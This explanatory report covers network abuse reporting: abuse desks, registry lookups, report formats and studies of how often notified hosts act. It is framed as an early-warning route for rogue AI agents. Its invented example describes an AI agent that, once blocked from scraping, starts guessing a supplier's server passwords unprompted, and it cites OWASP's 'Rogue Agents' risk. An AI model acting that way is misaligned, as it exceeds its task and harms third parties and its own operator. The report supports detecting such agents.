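# Network abuse reports as an early warning of rogue AI agents

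## How does a report of malicious traffic reach someone who can stop it?

A network abuse report tells an internet company that something on its network is doing harm, such as a rented server guessing passwords or a website collecting stolen card numbers. Anyone can send one, normally with evidence such as internet addresses, times and log extracts. The report goes to an abuse desk, a team at the network or hosting company that can warn or disconnect the customer responsible. Abuse reporting dates back to at least the 1990s and still runs mostly on email and web forms.

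AI agents may give these desks a new use. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a cloud account. If an agent starts attacking someone else's server, the attack is traffic like any other, and the server's owner may well complain about it. The complaint could then reach the person running the agent before they notice anything wrong.

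### Rogue and misused agents

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website. The site blocks the agent, which then starts guessing passwords for the supplier's server without anyone suggesting it. This is a rogue AI agent, meaning an AI system acting through tools or networks that takes harmful or unauthorised actions no person directed. If the shop owner had told it to break in, it would be a misused AI agent, meaning one that does harm because its operator told it to. The supplier's log could be identical in both cases.

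Security people use the word "rogue" more loosely. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, listed "Rogue Agents" among the ten main risks for applications built on AI agents. It described them in terms of misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended), concealment and self-directed action. The summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also includes agents that an outside attacker has taken over. Those agents are following a person's orders, so they aren't rogue under the narrower definition.

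For a recipient who sees only traffic, the right response depends on whether the customer ordered the attack or has an agent that went rogue. If the customer ordered it, closing the account is the obvious response, and a warning would reveal the complaint to an adversary. If the agent went rogue, the customer probably doesn't know and would stop it if told. Closing the account also wouldn't fix the model, which may be working for thousands of other customers, and only its developer can change how it behaves for all of them.

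Abuse desks already deal with customers who meant no harm. *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes rented servers that break its rules because they run vulnerable software, are badly configured or are controlled by an intruder. So a desk can treat a rogue agent much as it treats a hacked server, which is probably good enough for stopping the traffic. It is not enough for a warning, because the desk can close the case without learning the important fact, that software the customer chose to run sent the traffic on its own.

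### Finding the right mailbox

The victim's log nearly always contains the sender's IP address, the number from which a machine sends data and to which replies return, but often nothing else that identifies the sender. Addresses come in blocks, and each block has a holder. *The Internet Numbers Registry System*, from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, describes a hierarchy in which a central function, IANA, serves regional registries, which serve local registries (mostly internet providers) and other customers.

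Five regional registries keep public databases of who holds which IP addresses. ARIN covers the United States, Canada and many Caribbean and North Atlantic islands, while the RIPE NCC covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. ARIN's *Spam & Network Abuse Reporting* explains that the registry can neither investigate unwanted traffic nor stop it, though victims sometimes expect registries to do both.

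The oldest convention for addressing a report is to use a standard mailbox name. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) lists the mailboxes an organisation should support: abuse@ for "inappropriate public behaviour", noc@ for network infrastructure, and security@ for security bulletins and queries. A provider must keep abuse@ working at its main domain even when the customers causing the complaints use machines on subdomains. Crocker also warned that standard names would make it easier to flood a mailbox with junk.

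A victim needs a domain name to write to an abuse@ address, but the log may contain only an IP address. The victim can look up that IP address in WHOIS, a public service that returns the registry's entry for the surrounding block of addresses, including contacts. Its successor, RDAP, returns the same sort of information in a fixed structure that software can read. *JSON Responses for the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP)* (Hollenbeck and Newton, 2021) specifies one set of structures for both address registries and domain registries. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, made RDAP the definitive source of registration information for generic domain names, such as those ending in .com, from 28 January 2025 (ICANN, 2025).

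Registry entries often list several email addresses, and frustrated victims write to all of them. RIPE (2018) addresses this with a dedicated field, "abuse-c", which leads to a single mailbox for automatic and manual reports. Every block that the registry allocates directly and every autonomous system (a network that manages its own routing) needs one. Smaller blocks inherit the contact of the larger block around them unless their holder adds another. The registry checks each mailbox at least once a year. The RIPE NCC notes in its documentation that copying a complaint to the other addresses in the database won't speed it up.

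A published contact may still be a poor way to reach a provider. In Google Cloud's entry in ARIN's database, Google asks for complaints through web forms, warns that email may take longer, and says that complaints sent to any other contact "will be ignored". In mid-2026, the email contact still carried a note from ARIN that nobody had answered its attempts to validate the details since April 2022. Google may well read the mailbox anyway, since the note shows only that nobody there replied to ARIN.

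### Who receives the reports

Which company can help depends on what the victim has seen. An internet service provider can work out which household or office was using an IP address at a given moment. Large providers have separate contacts for different types of report. Verizon Business's ARIN entry, for example, lists one mailbox for copyright claims, another for email abuse, and a third for illegal use or network security problems. Much automated traffic comes from servers rented out by cloud and hosting companies, which can switch a server off.

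Domain registrars sell domain names. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* notes that a registrar can act only on a whole domain, so it is badly placed to deal with one bad page on an otherwise harmless site. GoDaddy sells both domain names and hosting, but if another company hosts a reported site, it tells the reporter to find that host.

Platforms such as code-sharing sites, forums and package registries (public libraries of software components) see what each account has uploaded or posted. They usually take reports through their own forms.

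Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) are often national bodies. Each collects warnings and passes them on within its constituency, which is a RIPE glossary's term for the people and networks it is responsible for. Some CERTs run large programmes to get infected machines cleaned. Security teams have their own structured format for exchanging incident details, IODEF, which IETF's *JSON-IODEF* (2020) adapted to JSON, the data format that most web software now uses.

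### What three companies do with a report

AWS accepts reports from anyone, customer or not. For an intrusion attempt, AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* ask for the date, time and time zone, the source addresses and ports, the targeted addresses or domains and their ports, and log extracts showing how intense the activity was and how long it lasted. The time matters because a cloud company gives the same address to one customer after another. In its ARIN database entry, Amazon describes a "dynamic hosting environment" and warns that without these details it can't tell who held the address at the time.

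The reporter first gets an automated confirmation. AWS staff then review the report, sometimes write back with questions, and notify the customer. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the notice contains the report and possibly the log extracts, and it goes to the account's primary contact and to a security contact if the customer has named one. The customer can dispute the complaint or ask for more time. AWS warns that it might block resources or suspend the account if the customer doesn't respond within 24 hours. It says suspension is rare and that it tries to disable only the resource at fault.

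AWS emails the reporter when it has resolved the case, but it does not disclose who the customer was. AWS says it mediates between reporters and customers where needed, and it shares information only with the permission of whoever controls the resource. A victim can therefore complain successfully without learning what attacked them.

On its cloud abuse form, Google asks for the service involved, the offending addresses or URLs and, if the reporter has them, the full HTTP request headers, which are lines of technical information that a program sends with each web request. Google prefers a separate submission for each address and accepts a log file with sensitive information removed. It does not promise on the form to tell the reporter the outcome. Neither AWS's list nor Google's form has a field for the kind of program that produced the traffic. The headers are the closest substitute, since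 a program's maker can set it up to include its name there.

Google Cloud notifies affected customers and expects them to remedy violations promptly. If they don't, its *Project suspension guidelines* allow it to suspend the project, which stops everything running in it. A customer who appeals must state what caused the problem, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether the project was compromised. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to asking why the abuse happened. A rogue agent would be an unusual answer, since the customer didn't intend the attack and no intruder was involved.

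Suspending a customer by mistake can do serious harm, which partly explains why abuse desks write to the customer first. In advice to customers, Google Cloud staff acknowledge that suspensions can cause severe outages and that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks. Google also supplies its abuse notices as machine-readable log entries and describes how a customer can use one to shut down a server automatically. Setting this up would be sensible for someone who leaves agents running overnight.

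Cloudflare mostly stands between websites and their visitors, absorbing attacks and passing along pages hosted on other companies' servers. Its address therefore appears in public records in place of the host's, as Cloudflare's *Abuse Policy* explains, and it receives many complaints about material it cannot delete. Under Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, it forwards these complaints to both the website's operator and its hosting provider, and gives the host the site's real IP address. Depending on the complaint, the reporter may also get details for following up. For some categories of complaint, the reporter can ask Cloudflare not to notify the operator.

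Cloudflare can remove content that it stores itself. Cloudflare's *Complaint types* requires reports of phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords) to include the domain and the exact link. Once Cloudflare has confirmed the page is phishing, it shows visitors a warning. Under Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations*, customers must answer reports within 24 hours or risk losing service. If a customer has no monitored abuse contact, the report goes to the host. Cloudflare would be involved in an agent's case mainly if the agent had put up a website, such as a fake login page. Dealing with password guessing from a rented server is up to whoever rents out the server.

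A host that forwards a complaint to its customer doesn't know whether the customer is a criminal or someone whose AI agent has gone rogue. Forwarding does little to stop a criminal, but it may be the best thing the host can do about a rogue agent, because the customer has the agent's full history and a reason to stop it.

### Reports that software can read

Abuse desks of this size can't review every report by hand. Cloudflare alone counted 258,592 phishing reports about content it hosts in the second half of 2025. Two formats are meant to let software sort the reports.

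*An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) defines the older format, the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF), which is for email. An ARF report has three parts: an explanation for human readers, a block of labelled fields for machines, and the offending email or at least its headers. The only required fields give the type of report, the program that generated it and the version of the format. The specification restricts ARF to email abuse and related issues. It does not define where to send a report, how to check its contents or how sender and recipient come to trust each other. It also requires recipients not to assume that the fields are accurate.

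X-ARF extends the idea to other kinds of network abuse. Abusix, a company that sells abuse-handling software, developed it with a community of reporters and network operators. Each kind of incident has a template with a minimum set of named fields, and reporters can send the completed report by email or any other route. Abusix's *XARF overview* lists several government CERTs, large internet providers and large cloud hosts among the adopters. Yet Abusix still needs more than 500 parsers, small programs that each decode one layout, to serve its customers. The company has a commercial reason to call the field disorganised, but its need for so many parsers is strong evidence that the description is accurate.

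The big abuse desks also differ in their support for automated reporting. AWS accepts reports only through its form or by email and has no API for submitting them. Cloudflare has one, but according to its *View and submit reports*, only certain paying customers can use it. Everyone else uses the public form.

### One report from start to finish

In this invented example, the shop owner's agent attacked the supplier's server from a server rented from AWS. The procedure that follows is the one AWS publishes.

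At 02:14 UTC on a Tuesday, the supplier's log starts to fill with failed logins from 203.0.113.40 over SSH, the usual way to operate a server remotely. After 1,900 attempts, a program named Fail2Ban blocks the address. Abusix's *XARF Use Cases* describes Fail2Ban as the most common open-source defence against this kind of attack, and X-ARF has a login-attack template to go with it. The supplier is now safe, and the incident could easily end here without the supplier telling anyone.

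The supplier's conscientious administrator looks up the address on Tuesday morning. The registry entry names Amazon, gives an abuse contact and lists the evidence Amazon requires. The administrator fills in the AWS form with both addresses, the port, the start and end times in UTC and twenty lines of log. Without the time zone, AWS might not have been able to tell whose server it was. AWS sends an automated confirmation with a case number.

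At AWS, a reviewer checks who held 203.0.113.40 at 02:14 and sends a notice with the log lines to the email address on the shop owner's account, an old one that the owner rarely checks. (Some people now let an agent handle their email, so the notice might reach the same agent it is about.) After the 24 hours pass, AWS suspends the account, the harshest measure available to it, which stops the rented server and the agent's work on it.

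AWS emails the administrator that it has resolved the case, without naming anyone. The shop owner, whose website has gone down with everything else in the account, finally reads the notice, goes through the agent's history and sees what happened. AWS asks what the customer has done to prevent a repeat, so the owner may write something like "I have switched off the agent" in an email to the abuse desk. The procedure doesn't require the owner to give more detail or to tell the agent's developer.

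### Five steps to a warning

By the usual standard the invented report was a success, because the traffic stopped. Judged as an early warning of rogue AI agents it achieved very little. A warning needs five things to happen:

1. **Someone notices.** Recording the traffic in a log isn't enough. A person or a program has to pick it out as harmful.
2. **Someone reports.** The victim has to go to some trouble over an attack that may already have failed, with little prospect of learning who was behind it.
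3. **The report reaches the right party.** For a hacked server that is the host, and through the host the customer. For a rogue agent it is the agent's operator, and if the fault lies in the model, its developer as well.
4. **That party acts.** It has to end the harm, by stopping the agent or closing the account. How often and how quickly desks manage this varies a great deal.
5. **Separate reports are joined into a pattern.** Someone has to see that several incidents have the same cause.

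The first four can be enough to stop a single agent, but the fifth is how anyone would learn that a particular model tends to do this. If forty shop owners ran the same agent on six different clouds, each abuse desk might close half a dozen unremarkable password-guessing cases, and each supplier would know only about its own case.

A single company can connect the reports it receives. In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare investigated the accounts behind copyright complaints and used what they had in common to automatically cut off storage for 59,843 related accounts. It could do this because it held the records of every account involved. In the case of the forty shop owners, no abuse desk would hold more than a fraction of the records, and the model's developer, the company best placed to recognise the pattern, would have received none of the reports.

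## How often and how fast do hosts and site owners act on reports?

The supplier in the invented case got a result within two days, but real reports are often less successful. Since 2011, researchers have tested this by finding large numbers of hacked or badly configured websites and reporting only some of them to the people responsible. Detailed reports help, but between a fifth and three fifths of the hacked sites that researchers reported in these experiments were still hacked when monitoring ended.

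None of the experiments involved AI agents, but the owner of a hacked website is a decent stand-in for the operator of a rogue agent, since neither meant any harm. The website's owner has a harder job, because removing malware takes skill or money, while the agent's operator may only need to switch the agent off.

### Why a raw clean-up rate flatters the reporter

The simplest measure of clean-up is the share of reported sites that are clean by a given day. StopBadware, a nonprofit that fought malicious websites, claimed a 67% clean-up rate for its reports, according to Dark Reading's *StopBadware Releases Best Practices for Reporting Malicious URLs*. But a hacked site can become clean without any report, because the owner may notice the problem or the attacker may move on.

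Some sites are cleaned up without a notice, so researchers need a comparison group that receives none to measure the effect of notices. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, included such a group in their study of malware sites that the public had reported to StopBadware over two months in autumn 2011. After 16 days, 62% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of the sites that received none.

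Suppose someone reports 1,000 hacked sites and finds 620 of them clean 16 days later. If Vasek and Moore's 45% applies, 450 of those 620, or nearly three quarters, would have been clean without a report. The reports would then account for the other 170, which is about one extra clean site for every six reports.

*I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier campaign to notify site owners about security certificates that browsers would soon reject. Some 90% of the sites fixed the problem within 40 days, but the notices made no statistically significant difference because the problem was so prominent that owners dealt with it anyway.

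Raw rates would probably overstate the effect of reports even more when the reports are about agents, because an agent often stops when its task ends. If the shop owner's agent guesses passwords for forty minutes and gives up, an abuse desk that opens the complaint the next morning will find that the attack has stopped. The desk can then close the case as resolved without having done anything, and the operator still won't know what the agent did.

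Speed figures have a similar problem, because the median clean-up time often covers only cleaned sites and so leaves out the worst cases. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) tracked two waves of infections by the same botnet, Asprox. The median fell from 11 days in the first wave to 4 days in the second, but hosts and owners cleaned a much smaller share of the second wave. The researchers suspect that only the more competent hosts managed to clean up at all.

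A survival curve avoids this by plotting the share of all sites still infected on each day. In the second Asprox wave, 90% of the sites without a notice were still infected after five days, compared with about 64% of those with one. Researchers also calculate a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the sites still infected in two groups get cleaned. For the second wave it was between 2.3 and 2.5, so on any day an infected site was more than twice as likely to get cleaned if someone had reported it.

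Checking whether a site is clean can be difficult. In the first wave, Asprox showed repeat visitors a harmless error message, so Çetin and colleagues had to keep changing the addresses they checked from. They counted a site as clean only if they never saw malicious behaviour from it again. They also counted pages that hosts had suspended as still infected, which probably makes hosts look slightly less responsive than they were.

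### Does it matter who sends the report?

Industry guidelines tell hosts to consider who is complaining, and one Dutch internet provider has a category of "trusted complainers". Çetin and colleagues therefore expected reports from a respected sender to work better. They drew a random sample of 486 Asprox-infected web addresses from a private feed that nobody else had used for notifications, and randomly divided it into four groups. They sent no reports for one group. For the others, they sent reports to both the hosting company and the site's owner, using a different sender for each group: an individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, and StopBadware. The reports differed only in the sender's address and a link to clean-up advice.

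| Sender | First wave: sites | Clean after 16 days | Second wave: sites | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual on Gmail | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Reports from every sender did significantly better than no report, but the differences between senders were not significant. StopBadware's 81% comes from only about twenty sites. In the second wave, which had larger groups, reports from the Gmail account did as well as those from the specialists.

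Hennig and colleagues got the same result a decade later with more familiar senders. Between April 2022 and November 2023, they had notices sent to the owners of 581 hacked German websites and none to the owners of 205 others. The hack redirected visitors from search engines to fake shops, but anyone who typed in the address saw the normal site, so owners could easily miss it. The senders were a university, Germany's federal CERT, and the hosting companies IONOS and GoDaddy. Some notices were neutral, others warned of damage to the site's reputation, and others said the host might block or suspend the site.

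After eight weeks and a reminder, owners had fixed 42% of the sites that received notices. The average time to a fix was about 40 days with a notice and 52 without. Observation stopped at day 56, and the averages appear to include sites that were still hacked then, so the true times are longer. Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. Assignment wasn't fully random, because the researchers always notified schools, hospitals, doctors and lawyers, and assigned the hosts' own customers to those hosts. This probably matters little for the main finding, which fits the earlier experiments.

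Google and the University of California, Berkeley, found much higher rates in a study of 760,935 website break-ins that Google detected in the year to June 2015. According to SecurityWeek, owners cleaned about 43% of the sites that Google only flagged in its search results, and nearly 55% where browsers also showed warnings and Google emailed the registered contacts. Owners who had signed up for Google's Search Console and received a direct alert there cleaned between 77% and 82%. Direct alerts surely help, but owners who sign up for Search Console are probably more attentive to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

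The Register (2016) reported that about 12% of the sites were compromised again within 30 days. Their owners had removed the malware without fixing the security hole that let it in. A rogue agent's operator could make a similar mistake by restarting the agent with the same model and permissions.

### Attacks in progress and mere weaknesses

Many of the larger experiments concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit but may not have. Owners fix these less often. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about exposed industrial control systems, firewall gaps and machines that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. Writing directly to the WHOIS contacts, with the details in the message itself, worked best. It significantly increased fixes, but most recipients still did nothing, and those who acted often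 fixed only part of the problem. Repeat notices didn't lead to more fixes.

In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied more than 24,000 popular domains that had either a WordPress flaw or a publicly readable folder of source code. They tested six kinds of email and sent no message to 3,934 of the domains. Some emails carried a digital signature, some had the university's logo, and one began with a friendly request for the right contact. Hennig and colleagues report the resulting fix rates as 24% for the exposed folders and 17% for the WordPress flaws.

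*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why hosts respond better to reports of hacked sites than to reports of vulnerable ones. It draws on interviews with people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Almost all said they would remove malicious material that was actively causing harm, such as a phishing page, and take the site offline if necessary. They mostly left customers to fix flaws in their own web software, because the contract covers the server and not what the customer installs on it.

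By that distinction, hosts would act on a report of an agent attacking another company's server. The companies that rent out virtual servers told Stivala and colleagues that they respond to reports of spam, port scanning (probing a machine for ways in) and attempts to knock services offline. But the agent itself is the customer's software, so a host that follows the same distinction would deal with the traffic and leave the agent alone.

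### Reports that never arrive

A report can fail because it never reaches anyone who could act on it. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still treats finding reliable contacts at scale as an unsolved problem. *Make notifications great again*, which describes several campaigns about badly configured nameservers (machines that help to translate domain names into addresses), calls reaching the right contacts "highly problematic". In those campaigns, notices worked for the parties they reached.

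Hosting companies are easier to find than their customers. Çetin and colleagues discarded fewer than ten web addresses because the host had no listed contact or the site was already clean. Most hosts in Stivala and colleagues' interviews also said WHOIS was the right place to look. Reaching the right company is harder when a host rents its servers from another company. One provider in those interviews owned no IP addresses and heard about abuse only through the firm it rented from. That provider may then have to go through a web agency to reach the site's owner.

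A report can get lost each time someone has to pass it on. Stock and colleagues decided against using CERTs and hosting companies as go-betweens because earlier studies had found that many didn't pass the information on. A complaint about a rogue agent might have to go from the cloud company to a reseller, then to the firm offering the agent as a service, and then to the customer who gave it the task.

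Fewer reports bounce when the sender collects addresses carefully. Hennig and colleagues collected theirs by hand from the legal notice on each website, and only two emails bounced. Few victims of a routine attack would take that much trouble, and a victim who has only the IP address of a rented server usually has no website to check. The lack of a bounce is also weak evidence that a report arrived, since a spam filter can discard a message without telling the sender. Stock and colleagues tried to distinguish delivered messages from discarded ones by including in some emails a logo that loaded from the university's server when the recipient opened the message.

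### Reports that nobody reads

Hennig and colleagues telephoned owners whose sites were still hacked after eight weeks and reached 210 of them. Each should have received two emails by then, but 89 said they knew nothing about a notice or couldn't remember one. The share can't be generalized to all owners, because everyone in this group had failed to fix their site, but it suggests that much of the inaction wasn't deliberate.

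The 42 owners who agreed to a longer interview gave ordinary reasons. One notice had gone to an old company account that somebody rarely checked. Another had probably arrived in a general mailbox while someone was on holiday. The subject line, "Important information", made the email look like advertising. Eleven people had opened the notice and taken it for spam, and one doubted that a federal office would scan small websites and write to their owners for free.

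This helps to explain why the threat of suspension achieved so little in that experiment, since a threat can't influence someone who never opens the email. It also suggests that the old email address in the shop owner's AWS account is a fairly typical problem.

Abuse desks are also overloaded with mail. Several companies interviewed by Stivala and colleagues said their abuse inboxes get large amounts of spam. Automated reporting adds to the load. In one host's records, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (*Tickets to Hide*, 2026) found a system that sent the same complaint every 15 seconds.

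Other channels may get more attention than email, but they take more work. Hennig and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which letters and phone calls did better than email. Stock and colleagues tried post, phone and social media on owners who hadn't responded, and concluded that none was more promising overall, because somebody has to find each address or make each call.

### Recipients with little reason to act

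In most cases nobody can force an abuse desk to act on a report. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Çetin and colleagues, 2017) surveys the incentives of the reporter, the intermediary (such as a host) and the owner of the abused machine or site. Reporters may be victims themselves, may want to help others, or may hope for help in return. The owner is the intermediary's paying customer. The intermediary can ignore the report, forward it, help with a repair, suspend the service or end the contract, and every option except ignoring the report takes time or loses it a customer.

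Hosting is cheap, so hosts can't afford much staff time for each customer. An employee at one large host told Stivala and colleagues about a "bajillion" tickets a day, and another described a unit of about 50 people with hundreds of thousands of clients. Staff at that scale can't study each customer's setup. Some also worry that they will be legally responsible if they change a customer's site and break it.

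Most of the abuse on hosts' servers also does the hosts little harm. "Our infrastructure does not care about phishing," one owner said. That owner's company still stops attacks from its servers because it feels responsible to the rest of the internet, so money isn't the only motive. But hosts generally watch for overloaded machines, and a compromised customer who uses few resources can go unnoticed for a long time. An agent guessing passwords slowly would be hard to notice for the same reason.

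People may describe their employers more favorably in interviews than the records would justify. Bijmans and colleagues had the records of a host in the Netherlands that had for years appeared on lists of the worst hosts. Dutch investigators had copied its files in a 2020 raid. The researchers sorted 1.3 million abuse reports from 2011 to 2020 and looked for any sign that the host had told the customer concerned.

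The company had notified customers about 2.6% of the reports. Copyright complaints make up three quarters of the total and lower the figure, but it is still below 10% without them. The researchers counted unclear matches in the company's favor. These figures count notices to customers, not removals, so the share of abuse that stopped could be higher or lower.

| Type of abuse | Reports | Share that led to a notice | Median hours to the notice |
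|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and other harmful material | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 |
| Botnet control servers and floods of traffic | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 |

This host was more than twice as likely to pass on a spam complaint as one about password guessing, though industry guidelines rank password guessing as more serious. The reason was Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of addresses to block. If the host ignored it, Spamhaus could list larger and larger ranges of the host's addresses. In 2011 it listed all of them, and thousands of innocent customers could no longer send email. About 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports led to a notice, as did 84% of its reports about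 botnet control servers.

Government pressure also worked. As the Dutch justice ministry focused on bad hosts, the notice rate for child abuse material rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020. The company also reacted when an outgoing attack from a customer slowed its network. It terminated four customers over such floods of traffic, and the records contain no terminations for any other kind of abuse.

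Fail2Ban, the program that blocked the agent in the invented case, can send abuse reports automatically. It produced at least 57,562 of the reports to this host, or 39% of those in the table's row for malware, phishing and password guessing, but they rarely led to a notice. Repeated complaints didn't help much either. One customer drew 29,623 within two years, mostly about port scanning, and this had no apparent effect on how often the host passed them on. In rare cases, a burst of reports about one customer prompted a message.

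This host was unusually bad, and its response rates are surely far below those of a large cloud company that threatens suspension after 24 hours. Its incentives are more common. Failed password guesses against someone else's server don't harm the host they come from, and a lone victim can't put the email of the host's other customers at risk. Whether a host acts on a complaint about a rogue agent would therefore often depend on its goodwill or its own rules.

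Site owners also respond to consequences, if they notice them. Hennig and colleagues describe an experiment with German websites that used Google Analytics without a required privacy setting. Between 34% and 76% of owners fixed the problem, depending on the sender, wording and channel, and letters worked better than email. Messages from a university's law group that warned of fines did significantly better than messages from its computer scientists. The threat was concrete and the fix was presumably quick, so these owners were in a position closer to that of someone who can simply switch off an agent.

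### Evidence that gets a response

Vasek and Moore tested how the content of a malware report affects cleanup. Short notices with minimal information about the malware worked about as well as sending nothing. Of the sites that were sent detailed notices, 32% were clean within a day, compared with 13% of the sites that were sent none. A second notice from another source had no additional effect.

Çetin and colleagues' detailed reports gave the exact web address, the IP address, the date and time of detection, the name of the malware and a description of its behaviour. They also linked to a page of clean-up advice, which only about 9% of hosts and 7% of site owners visited. The hosts that visited had cleaned more sites after three days, but over the full 16 days the difference wasn't statistically significant. It seems safer to put everything important in the message, as Li and colleagues also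 found.

The hosting staff Stivala and colleagues interviewed also said they looked for logs or a demonstration of the problem, then visited the site to see for themselves. A report from a random-looking Gmail address made them suspicious, but good evidence could overcome that.

This seems to clash with the records in Bijmans and colleagues' study, where the sender made an enormous difference, but the senders differed in more than reputation. Ignoring an email from StopBadware carried no penalty, while Spamhaus could cut off a host's mail. Netcraft, a phishing specialist, checked cases thoroughly, supplied detailed information and kept watching until the page was gone, and 72% of its phishing reports led to a notice. Reputation probably matters less than the evidence and follow-up that tend to come with it.

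Recipients also need to be able to confirm the problem. Clean-up rates fell in the second Asprox wave, when the malicious pages appeared only at particular links that kept changing. Four of the owners Hennig and colleagues interviewed couldn't reproduce the hack, and eleven thought they had already fixed it.

An agent's attack may be even harder to confirm, because it leaves no page to visit and the same agent may behave well when its operator runs the task again. The operator would have to find the original run in the agent's history. The most useful details for finding it are the exact times of the attack and the address of the targeted machine, both of which AWS already asks for.

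## Do ISPs and national response teams get compromised machines cleaned?

Many victims never send a report, so some organisations look for compromised machines themselves and warn the networks those machines are on. Most of the machines are in homes, and only the internet service provider (ISP) knows which household was using an address. In a trial at one European ISP, emailing infected customers made no measurable difference. Nearly all of them dealt with the problem when the ISP cut off most of their internet access, but few ISPs go that far. The warning systems also depend on recognising known malware and weaknesses, so they would probably miss an AI agent attacking one company from a rented server.

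### How a warning reaches a household

The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that shares its data for free, is one of the main sources of warnings. It supports more than 10,000 organisations, including 201 national response teams (CERTs), according to its *The Shadowserver Alliance* (2026). It scans the internet many times a day for compromised or badly configured devices. It also detects attackers with honeypots, which are decoy systems that have no real users.

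Its third method works on botnets, which are groups of compromised machines that one operator controls. The machines have to contact the operator's servers for instructions. If defenders take over a domain name that the machines contact, they can direct it to their own server, called a sinkhole, and record the address of every machine that connects.

Shadowserver sends a free daily report to each network owner or national CERT that has signed up, covering its own part of the internet. A CERT can pass its data on to the ISPs. Each ISP then looks up which customer had each reported IP address and decides whether to tell them. The customer has to find the infected device, because the ISP usually can't identify it from outside the home.

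Many infections are missed before any customer is warned. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, compared three ways of detecting Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and other household devices. A darknet, which is a range of unused addresses where any arriving traffic is suspicious, picked up about 150 infected addresses a day at the ISP they studied. Another, Shadowserver's list, included only about a tenth as many. The ISP acted only on that list, so on a typical day most of its infected customers weren't considered for a warning.

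ISPs may also ignore most of the infections they could know about. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) describes a large ISP with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Security researchers at the time typically estimated that 5% of connected machines were infected, which would be 200,000 at that ISP. Even if the true rate was 1%, the ISP was contacting about one in forty infected customers each month.

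### Infections concentrate in a few networks

With support from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Van Eeten and colleagues studied whether ISPs were the right companies to pressure. They used a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used, so everything it received was spam. Between 2005 and 2008, about 138 million IP addresses contacted the trap. Botnets sent most spam in those years, so an IP address that sent spam was a fair sign of an infected machine.

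The researchers matched the addresses to 200 ISPs that together held most of the market in 40 countries. In 2008, ten of those ISPs accounted for around 30% of the world's spam-sending addresses, and fifty accounted for more than half. The other 150 added only eight percentage points. A government or industry group that wants infected machines cleaned can therefore reach a large share of them by dealing with a few dozen companies.

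ISPs of similar size also differed about a hundredfold in how many infected machines they had. Within the United States and Germany the difference was still at least tenfold, so national law and wealth can't explain all of the variation. The same 34 ISPs were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years. Counting addresses is imprecise, since one machine can use several and several machines can share one, but the patterns held when the researchers used spam volume or daily averages instead. An ISP's own decisions seem to make a large difference.

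This is encouraging for botnets but less so for AI agents. Çetin and colleagues saw Mirai on 96 million addresses between January 2016 and April 2018. Of these, 88% belonged to home broadband networks and only 0.2% to hosting companies. Some people run agents on a computer at home, where the ISP could find them. But a programme built around ISPs and households can't reach an agent on a rented server, like the shop owner's.

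### Six years of Conficker

Several countries set up national anti-botnet centres to get ISPs more involved. A typical centre collects data on infected machines, notifies ISPs and offers their customers help through a website or call centre. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested whether these centres sped up the removal of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008.

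Conficker suits this kind of test because its makers lost control of it early. An industry group took over or blocked the domains that infected machines contacted, and the resulting sinkholes recorded those machines for almost six years. With the attackers gone, the infection counts mostly reflect how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period.

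The researchers counted addresses per hour. German customers typically got a new address every day while Dutch ones could keep theirs for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was. They then fitted a curve to each of 62 countries. After the peak, the number of infected machines follows

bots(*t*) = *H* · e^(−γ*t*)

where *H* is the number at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then and γ is the clean-up rate. The median country had a γ of 0.009. After a year that leaves e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 63% of the machines, so the median country got rid of 37% a year. At that rate, some 15% would still be infected four years after the peak.

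Countries with anti-botnet centres did no better. The researchers compared clean-up rates in countries with and without a centre and got a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Only about half a dozen countries had a centre, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Germany's centre also opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker was over. Still, the researchers found no sign of the large improvement supporters would have hoped for.

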